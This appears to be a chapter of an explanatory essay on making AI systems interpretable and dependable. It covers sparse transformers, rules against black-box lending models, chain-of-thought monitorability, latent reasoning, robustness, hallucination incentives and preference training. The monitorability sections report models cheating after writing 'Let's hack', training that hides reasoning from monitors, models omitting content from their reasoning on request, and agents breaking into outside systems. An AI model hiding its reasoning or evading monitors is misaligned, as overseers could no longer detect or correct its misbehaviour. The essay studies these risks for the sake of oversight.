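No one has made an interpretable language model that competes with the leading ones, but researchers at OpenAI have tried to build small ones that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each part of the network could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

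The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as ending a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained, called the circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

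The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One component detects that a quotation has begun, another registers whether the mark was single or double, and a third copies this information to where the quotation ends. When the researchers deleted only circuits like this, the models became much worse at the tasks, which is good evidence that the explanations were faithful.

Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they confirmed that long lists caused the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A faithful explanation can therefore improve testing by showing researchers where to look for failures.

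Making a network easier to understand considerably reduces its capability, though developers can offset some of the loss with more computing power. For a network of a given size, removing more weights made it easier to understand but less capable. A larger network with the same number of remaining weights improved on both counts. But Gao and colleagues call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever match the most capable ones. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number by commercial standards. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they mostly can't do in ordinary models.

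Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between them, so that researchers could study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. Early results were promising, but the sparse model would be a post hoc explanation, and someone would have to check that it was faithful to the ordinary model.

### Requiring interpretable models where they do equally well

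Rudin proposes a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. In principle, this would not reduce accuracy. The ban would probably cover COMPAS and some credit scores, but not most image recognition.

It is hard to establish that such a model exists. A lender can truthfully say it found none after a half-hearted search. A serious search takes skill and time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Crook and colleagues add that a fair comparison would give the black box's developers the same time to explain their model. Rudin answers that avoiding a flawed model is worth a few extra weeks of an analyst's time, which seems right for prisons and hospitals.

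The law would also have to define "equally well". If a lender tests a model on 2,000 loans and it gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. Testing both models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but small differences will still be partly luck. If the law allowed no margin, a lender could choose a black box over an explainable model because of a meaningless fraction of a point. If it allowed a margin of one point, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year might have to make 1,000 more mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and those people might prefer a more accurate decision to a clear explanation.

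Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, so any test of equal performance should compare results for different groups as well as the average.

Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This avoids having to define equal accuracy in advance. It would also make organisations try the simple methods, which they may have little commercial reason to do because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

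Babic and Cohen think an organisation should use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that a black box would be more suitable. They reject a general ban on black boxes because it would hold back useful technology. But they would accept some loss of accuracy in criminal justice, and perhaps in allocating organs, so that people could see the actual grounds for a decision and appeal against it.

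For decisions based on tabular data, this presumption is reasonable, and Rudin's reporting rule would be a good way to apply it. The simple model is often nearly as accurate as the complex one, and when it is much less accurate, as with the bicycle rentals, a test will usually show it. The lender's directors could then see how many more bad loans a points score would bring and decide whether that was too many. For photographs and text, developers would overcome the presumption so often that it would add little besides paperwork.

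## Whether language models should be built to keep their reasoning readable

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This chain of thought gives people something to inspect that an image classifier does not, although nobody can read the model itself the way a loan officer reads a points score. Developers adopted chain of thought because it made models more capable, and its readability was an added benefit. Newer models can do more without it, so developers now have to decide whether to keep the reasoning readable and what they would give up to do so.

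### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network takes in all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose a lender asks such a model whether an applicant's monthly debt payments of $450, $380 and $410 exceed 40% of her $3,000 monthly income. The model may write that the payments total $1,240, then that this is 41.3% of $3,000, and finally that the answer is yes. Once "1,240" is part of the text, the network can use it like any other input, so it doesn't have to do the addition and the division in a single step.

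Developers first got models to write out their reasoning by asking them to think step by step. They now train reasoning models to do so with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of reasoning that preceded high scores. The grader normally ignores the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training therefore shapes the reasoning by how much it helps, not how it looks, so it can contain things that a polished answer would leave out. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating at a task.

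### Why the text carries real information

Nearly all the leading language models are transformers, in which the calculation for each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones, but never from the layers above. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which it then takes in as input.

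This limits how long a calculation the network can do silently. With L layers, it can carry out at most about L steps in sequence before it has to write something. If it writes n tokens, the limit rises to about

n × L.

A network with 100 layers that writes 500 tokens can do up to 50,000 steps, each depending on the one before. If a problem needs 2,000 such steps, the network has to write some of its intermediate work in the text.

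Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to write reasoning down from a tendency to do so. A model could probably compare two small numbers silently, but it may spell out the comparison because people do so in the text it learned from. The need gives stronger assurance, since a model can lose a habit more easily than it can do without working memory. It still doesn't guarantee that people can follow the text, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. But models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and by default they use words much as people do.

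### Why it need not be faithful

A chain of thought can be necessary and still leave out something important. Suppose the lender's model writes out the debt calculation and recommends a refusal, but the applicant's postcode also pushed it towards refusing. The text is correct, but it doesn't reveal the postcode's influence. A tester could change the written debt ratio from 41.3% to 31.3% and let the model continue. If it still recommended a refusal, the written ratio would not have determined the recommendation. If it switched to approval, the ratio mattered, but the postcode might have mattered too. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore distinguishes several levels of necessity instead of treating written reasoning as either necessary or not.

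A refused loan applicant shouldn't accept the model's chain of thought as the lender's explanation. The lender can learn more about the refusal by running her application again with a different postcode.

Researchers who want to oversee models often ask for monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, produce more activity than people can follow, so developers now usually have another model read the reasoning and alert them to problems.

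*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability separately: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text includes the reasoning the answer needed. The debt calculation above is legible, but its coverage is incomplete.

OpenAI tested monitorability more directly in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), using 13 evaluations of three types. In the first type, researchers change the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In the second, they use problems with only a few possible solutions and see whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. In the third, they see whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated.

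*Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, defines the score as the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every true case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that wrote more reasoning were generally easier to monitor. There were exceptions, such as one test of whether models tailor moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. Asking the model a follow-up question about its behaviour also helped, mostly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying rather than the reply itself.

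### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Writing is a narrow channel. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

of information. The network's internal state at that moment might consist of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but the gap is large enough to tempt engineers to let the model pass its internal numbers forward directly. They call this latent reasoning.

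One way to do latent reasoning is to feed the network's final internal state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Another is to run the text through the same layers several times before choosing a token. A 40-layer network that makes four passes gets 160 sequential steps per token but needs to store only 40 layers' worth of parameters. Latent reasoning could also be faster. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning has to run its whole network 2,000 times in a row, and it would need fewer runs if each could pass more of its work to the next.

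A model built like this might write down none of its reasoning, or it might write as much as before but leave out more of what matters. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared looped models on eight tasks at different numbers of passes. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in how much the models wrote. Developers therefore can't judge how such a design affects monitorability by checking that the text is still long.

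It is uncertain how common these designs will become. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant.

### The case for protecting readability

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from the main AI companies, the UK institute and elsewhere, argued for protecting readable reasoning in July 2025. They wrote that the worst things an AI agent could do, such as sabotaging research while avoiding detection, probably take a lot of planning. Today's models have to do long planning in text, so a monitor has a chance of catching it. This advantage depends on how companies currently build and train models, and a company could lose it unintentionally.

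They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer that adopts a design without readable reasoning should document the decision, and one that sees monitorability fall during training might return to an earlier version of the model. This makes readability a default goal in the same sense as explainability, because a developer that gives it up has to explain why.

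The best-known practical advice is to avoid training a model directly on how its reasoning looks. Suppose the lender's developers penalise any chain of thought that mentions a postcode. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model stop using postcodes, or by making it stop mentioning them while still using them. The developers would see no postcodes in the text either way, and they would have lost their best means of telling which had happened.

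Korbak and colleagues raise a related worry about showing reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but the company would then have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning inoffensive, which could make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it. Their worry complicates the view that explanations should always go to the people affected, because showing an explanation to the public can lead a company to make it less useful.

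Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may change how it reasons in writing. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitorability can also suffer when the reward is badly specified. OpenAI has disclosed that its graders accidentally saw some models' reasoning during training. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. So some exposure may do little harm, though nobody knows how much is safe.

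The advice has limits, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Training on the steps of reasoning might make models behave better, and a firm rule against it would rule that out. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a method that trains on the reasoning in order to make it more informative. It rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls after reading the reasoning:

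information gained = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading.

If a lender's model refuses half of all applicants, someone who hasn't read its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If reading the reasoning lets them predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information.

The method doesn't require a monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict harmful responses from models whose reasoning hadn't deteriorated. This is a promising exception to the rule, but a text can predict an output without giving its cause. For example, "Her debts are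 too high, so refuse" predicts the refusal perfectly even if her postcode caused it. Developers who use the method would still need to test for influences that the text leaves out.

### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's 2025 study provides the best available evidence of what developers would give up to keep reasoning readable. The researchers trained a series of models, the largest using about 100 times as much computation in initial training as the smallest, and gave them the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared monitorability at equal levels of ability.

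OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. A larger model can do more within each pass, so less of its work has to appear in the text. But the smaller model needs more computation to perform as well, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem after writing 500 tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 5,000. Running a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives

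large model: 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations

small model: 2 × 20 billion × 5,000 = 200 trillion operations.

In this invented case, the more readable answer takes twice as much computation. The user will probably also wait longer, since the small model writes ten times as many tokens one after another, though it writes each one faster. If the large model used the extra computation to reason for longer, the answers would be slightly better, so choosing readability also means giving up some ability.

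The size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one in the middle of the series didn't fit the trend. The study also didn't measure waiting times, or ability on tasks unlike those in training. But the result means that, at least for models of that generation, an organisation could pay for readability where it needed it. For example, a bank could run the small model for an agent that moves customers' money and the large one for drafting its newsletter.

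### How much models now do without writing

The outlook was fairly reassuring when OpenAI published that study in December 2025, as the two large reinforcement-learning runs it examined had not noticeably harmed monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning, which suggested that they would struggle to disguise it.

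OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The technology news site The Stack quoted its model card, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional. OpenAI also disputed a report that a new technique had made the model's reasoning less transparent.

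The UK institute has since measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while Astra solved problems that would take about 40. An outside test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and estimated the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

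The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. The technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws the same conclusion from pre-release tests of models.

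Part of the cause seems to be the main way that developers improve models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, their product is 1/512 and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies use the measure to compare their progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

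Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without text. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all leading companies to publish their own figures.

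More pretraining may make models better at reasoning silently, because people often write down a conclusion without the steps that led to it, and a model that predicts the conclusion well has to do some of those steps internally. If that is right, developers can't keep reasoning readable just by avoiding latent reasoning and leaving the chain of thought alone. They would also have to limit pretraining, or use smaller models for sensitive work and accept weaker performance.

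Readable reasoning is still useful, because a transformer has to write to sustain a long plan, and companies give agents projects that take much longer than a 40-minute problem. But when a monitor finds nothing wrong, that is now weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because the model could plan more kinds of misbehavior without writing them down. Tomek Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, said that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

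The release also shows how little a reporting rule can achieve by itself. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, and OpenAI measured and published the decline, but it released the model anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice turns the evaluation the 2025 paper asked for into a filing to the AI Office. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, go further. Writing after a summer in which several companies' agents had broken into outside computer systems, they argue that capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Their rule is too strong for a model that only translates menus. For agents with access to systems they could damage, it seems about right to expect a developer to show that some other safeguard makes up for the lost monitoring.

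### Explaining models from the inside

The obvious candidate for such a safeguard is to read the network's internal numbers directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network's parts do and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether it can succeed at the necessary scale.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called interpretability research urgent in an April 2025 essay. He fears that developers will build very powerful systems before anyone understands how they work, and hopes that interpretability will be able to detect most of a model's problems by 2027. Without it, he argues, people can test a model for particular dangers but can't see what produces its behaviour.

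Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the effort misguided a month later. They argue that a large network, like the weather or a brain, is a complex system whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few mechanisms that a person could hold in mind. In their view, years of research had produced little of practical use. They would rather start from broad patterns of activity across the network and work downwards. Hendrycks doubts that studying models part by part is a good way to understand them, but he isn't against trying to understand them, since he also signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

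In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons, the basic units of a network, are already understandable in ordinary networks. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one treats each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. He was disputing one reason for pessimism, many researchers' conclusion that a single neuron usually responds to a mix of unrelated things. Many had built elaborate tools to separate those things, while others had trained special networks, such as weight-sparse models, to be tidier.

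This would make the work much easier, but understanding most of the neurons is not the same as understanding most of what the network does. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, each with a 90% chance of being understandable. If the chances are independent, the probability that a researcher can understand all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The researcher would also have to work out how the neurons combine.

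The pessimists' argument applies best to complete explanations. Partial methods revealed that a network was reading the markers at the edge of an X-ray, without compressing the whole network. But showing that a model has no dangerous tendency requires knowing that the unexplained part is harmless too, and on this point Hendrycks and Hiscott have the stronger argument for now. Korbak and colleagues also think that reliable tools for overseeing language models through interpretability will take further breakthroughs. OpenAI treats written reasoning and interpretability as complementary, which makes sense as long as the two tend to miss different problems.

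### If explanation never catches up

All of this may fail to keep pace with more complex models. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that models will get harder to explain as they grow, and that people may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction of a model as complex as a brain. Nor can they expect explanations to stay objective or free of politics. But Sarkar thinks losing the race is "less problematic than it seems", because models come before explanations, and models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are wrong.

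The history of aspirin and lithium suggests there is some truth in this. Even a mistaken explanation can help. A loan officer who is told that a network refused an applicant because of a recent job change may check the employment record and find an error, even if the refusal had a different cause.

Her case works because she goes on to check a fact. But when people use an explanation for reassurance, a false one may stop them from looking further.

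Sarkar's optimism is therefore most convincing where people can judge the result without the explanation. A proof that a computer has checked is correct however the model found it, so if the model's reasoning is unreadable, a mathematician loses little except insight. A company that lets an agent alter its payment systems can rarely check the agent's actions as completely, so it has good reason to accept a slower or slightly less capable model for that work if its monitors can follow the reasoning.

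## What dependability costs in accuracy and variety

Making a system's reasoning readable takes computing time and reduces some of its ability. Dependability also has drawbacks, which vary with what people mean by it. They may want a system to withstand disturbed inputs, never to say anything false, or to give the same good answer every time. Mathematicians have proved that robustness and truthfulness can each involve trade-offs, and experiments suggest that consistency does too.

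### Robustness against accuracy

Noise too faint to see can fool an image classifier, so researchers report two accuracy figures for a model. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed. For example, the adversary may be allowed to shift each number in the input by up to a small amount ε.

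*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two can conflict. Its example has one strong feature and many weak ones. In the lender's terms, suppose half of all applicants will repay and half will default. The strong feature is the payment record, which is +1 or −1 and matches the outcome with probability p = 0.95. The weak features are 10,000 details of how the applicant uses her phone. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for people who will repay and −0.03 for people who will default.

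One phone detail is almost useless by itself, since its sign is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has an expected value of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. That puts the expected value three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A model that averages the phone data is more accurate than one that uses the payment record.

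An adversary who can shift every number by up to 0.06 can make a future defaulter's phone data look exactly like a repayer's, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift moves a payment record only from −1 to −0.94, which still correctly indicates default.

No cleverer way of combining the features avoids this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a model with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

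δp / (1 − p).

To see why, take 10,000 applicants. For 500 of them, the payment record is misleading and the phone data are right. A model with 99% standard accuracy can make only 100 mistakes, so even if it makes all of them here, it follows the payment record for at most one in five of these 500 people. The adversary then reverses everyone's phone data. That leaves 9,500 applicants whose payment record is right and whose phone data are wrong. The model can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from the earlier kind, so it again follows the payment record at most one time in five, which gives 1,900 correct answers out of 10,000. The formula gives the same result:

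0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The lender can achieve the results in the last row by using only the payment record. In this example, the lender gives up four points of standard accuracy, a fairly small loss, and gains 76 points under attack. More data would not remove that loss, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the facts about applicants.

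Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar with real images. They used adversarial training, in which a program finds the most damaging change to each training example and trains the model on the altered version. Compared with ordinary training, this raised standard accuracy when there were few examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more. Unexpectedly, the pixels that most affected the robust models' answers tended to follow shapes a person would recognise, so robustness may make a model easier to explain.

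The main reply is that real images may not resemble the example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in standard image datasets, pictures of different classes differ by much more than the changes an adversary may make. A model could put its boundary in the gap, and no permitted change would move a picture across it. On this account, accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, and accuracy is lost because training methods produce models that generalise badly or whose output changes too sharply when the input changes slightly. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's models may get some of their accuracy from brittle features, and will lose it when training removes those features.

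In practice the conflict has shrunk but not disappeared. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller changes to an image. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on a set of small photographs altered to fool the model. Ordinary models score close to 100% on the unaltered photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would raise the 74% to about 90% at most. They estimated that people would also level off at about 90%, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, a fault in the test that accounts for part of the remaining gap.

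All of this concerns a deliberate worst case. Under ordinary changes in conditions, the more accurate models tend to remain more accurate. When Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, every model did worse on them, but the models that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. A lender opening a branch in another city therefore has little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of robustness, though it has more reason if applicants can buy an app that adjusts their phone data.

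### Never producing a false output

A language model that only wrote "I am a language model" would never produce a false statement. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) use this example in *On the Limits of Language Generation* to show that truthfulness alone is easy. They ask whether a model can avoid invalid outputs and still produce all the valid ones.

Their framework is a game called language generation in the limit, introduced by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also proved the results about simple rules and fairness. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the generator must produce a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and has not yet been revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some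 generator can always succeed, provided the languages on the list can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

This is surprising because it is usually impossible to identify the adversary's language from examples. Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for every n, the set of integers from −n upwards. If the adversary has revealed 4, −3 and 10, the generator can safely produce 5, 6, 7 and so on, since every set on the list that contains −3 also contains every integer above it.

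But it can't tell whether −4 is valid. If it never goes below the lowest number it has seen, it will never be wrong, but it will always leave out infinitely many numbers if the adversary picked all the integers. If it does go lower, it will be wrong whenever the adversary picked the set that starts at −3.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict is common. If nobody can identify the languages on a list from examples, no generator in a broad class can achieve both validity and breadth, which is the ability to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. The class includes language models and any other program that writes one token at a time. For generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, the result holds even if they are allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings. Later work showed that for many lists, no generator of any kind can achieve both.

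In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a generator could satisfy the original rules while leaving out most valid strings. It could produce only powers of 10, or only "this generator is very good" with more and more "very"s. They measure coverage by ranking the valid strings by importance and finding what share of the first n the generator produces before the adversary reveals them, as n grows. The best share a deterministic generator can guarantee is 1/2. This rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the generator can use chance and the adversary can't react to what it produces.

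The adversary causes the loss of half the language. It can keep revealing the most important string that is left, so even a generator that knew the language from the start could guarantee no more than half. By this averaged measure, requiring a deterministic generator to be valid does not reduce the coverage it can guarantee. However, the average can hide gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) uses a local measure of coverage and proves that for some lists, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language thinly covered.

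These theorems need some care when people apply them to chatbots, because a valid string is one that belongs to the chosen set, not necessarily a true statement. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about a related framework, in which a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

The generator in the game also receives only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it receives invalid ones too, it can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of languages. In the example with whole numbers, it could treat every number as valid until it received −4 as an invalid example. Developers give language models roughly this kind of feedback when people mark answers as bad, so the theorem supports correcting models more than it supports tolerating their mistakes.

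### Guessing and abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many false statements to the way developers train and test models. Pretraining teaches a model patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining, provided its probabilities match the text it learned from. False statements aren't inevitable, since a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

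Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the scoring on most tests favors guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column here adds each model's score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost a point.

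| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Ranked by accuracy, the model that was wrong three-quarters of the time comes first.

Kalai and colleagues want the widely used tests to state a confidence target t and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

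c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% likely to be right expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a simple safeguard: the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers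 that they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

A system that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some correct ones, as we would expect from the theorems about breadth. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who has to act today may prefer an answer that is 60% likely to be right to no answer. The system can often give her one without overstating its confidence, for instance by saying that a birthday is probably in autumn instead of naming a day.

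The penalty for a wrong answer rises quickly with the target t, from 9 points at t = 0.9 to 999 at t = 0.999. An absolute ban on false outputs corresponds to t = 1, where the penalty is infinite and the system has to withhold any answer that could conceivably be wrong.

### Consistency against variety

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. For part of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind they prefer. In the standard version, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by

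e^(r/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, estimated from people's choices, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a model is equally likely to compare time to a river, a thief, a fire or a train. People prefer the river to each of the others in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward one unit higher. If β is 0.25, the river's weight rises to e⁴ ≈ 54.6, while the others stay at 1. The trained model will choose the river with probability 54.6/57.6, or about 95% of the time. The other three together fall to about 5%, although people preferred them in 27% of their comparisons with the river.

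West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much variety a model loses when it is trained further after pretraining. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1, which had only been pretrained, with four versions that had been trained further. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model gave fairly evenly spread answers, but the other versions strongly favoured 7. In sequences of ten numbers, those versions avoided repeats, as people do when they try to make up a random sequence, although truly random sequences usually contain several.

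The models also played rock paper scissors and a game of hide and seek against a program that had access to the probability of each possible move and countered the most likely one. The table shows the larger models' percentage of wins minus their percentage of losses.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
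| Tulu, trained on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own recipe | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Preference training is only part of the cause, since the version trained just to imitate example answers also did worse than the base model. But in both games, the version with preference training did even worse.

West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics. In all four, human judges chose a poem by the base model as the most original and one by a further-trained model as the most pleasant. Across all the poems, people's overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This fits the idea that training on preferences rewards agreeable writing, but each contest had only five poems per model, so it is weak evidence about poetry in general.

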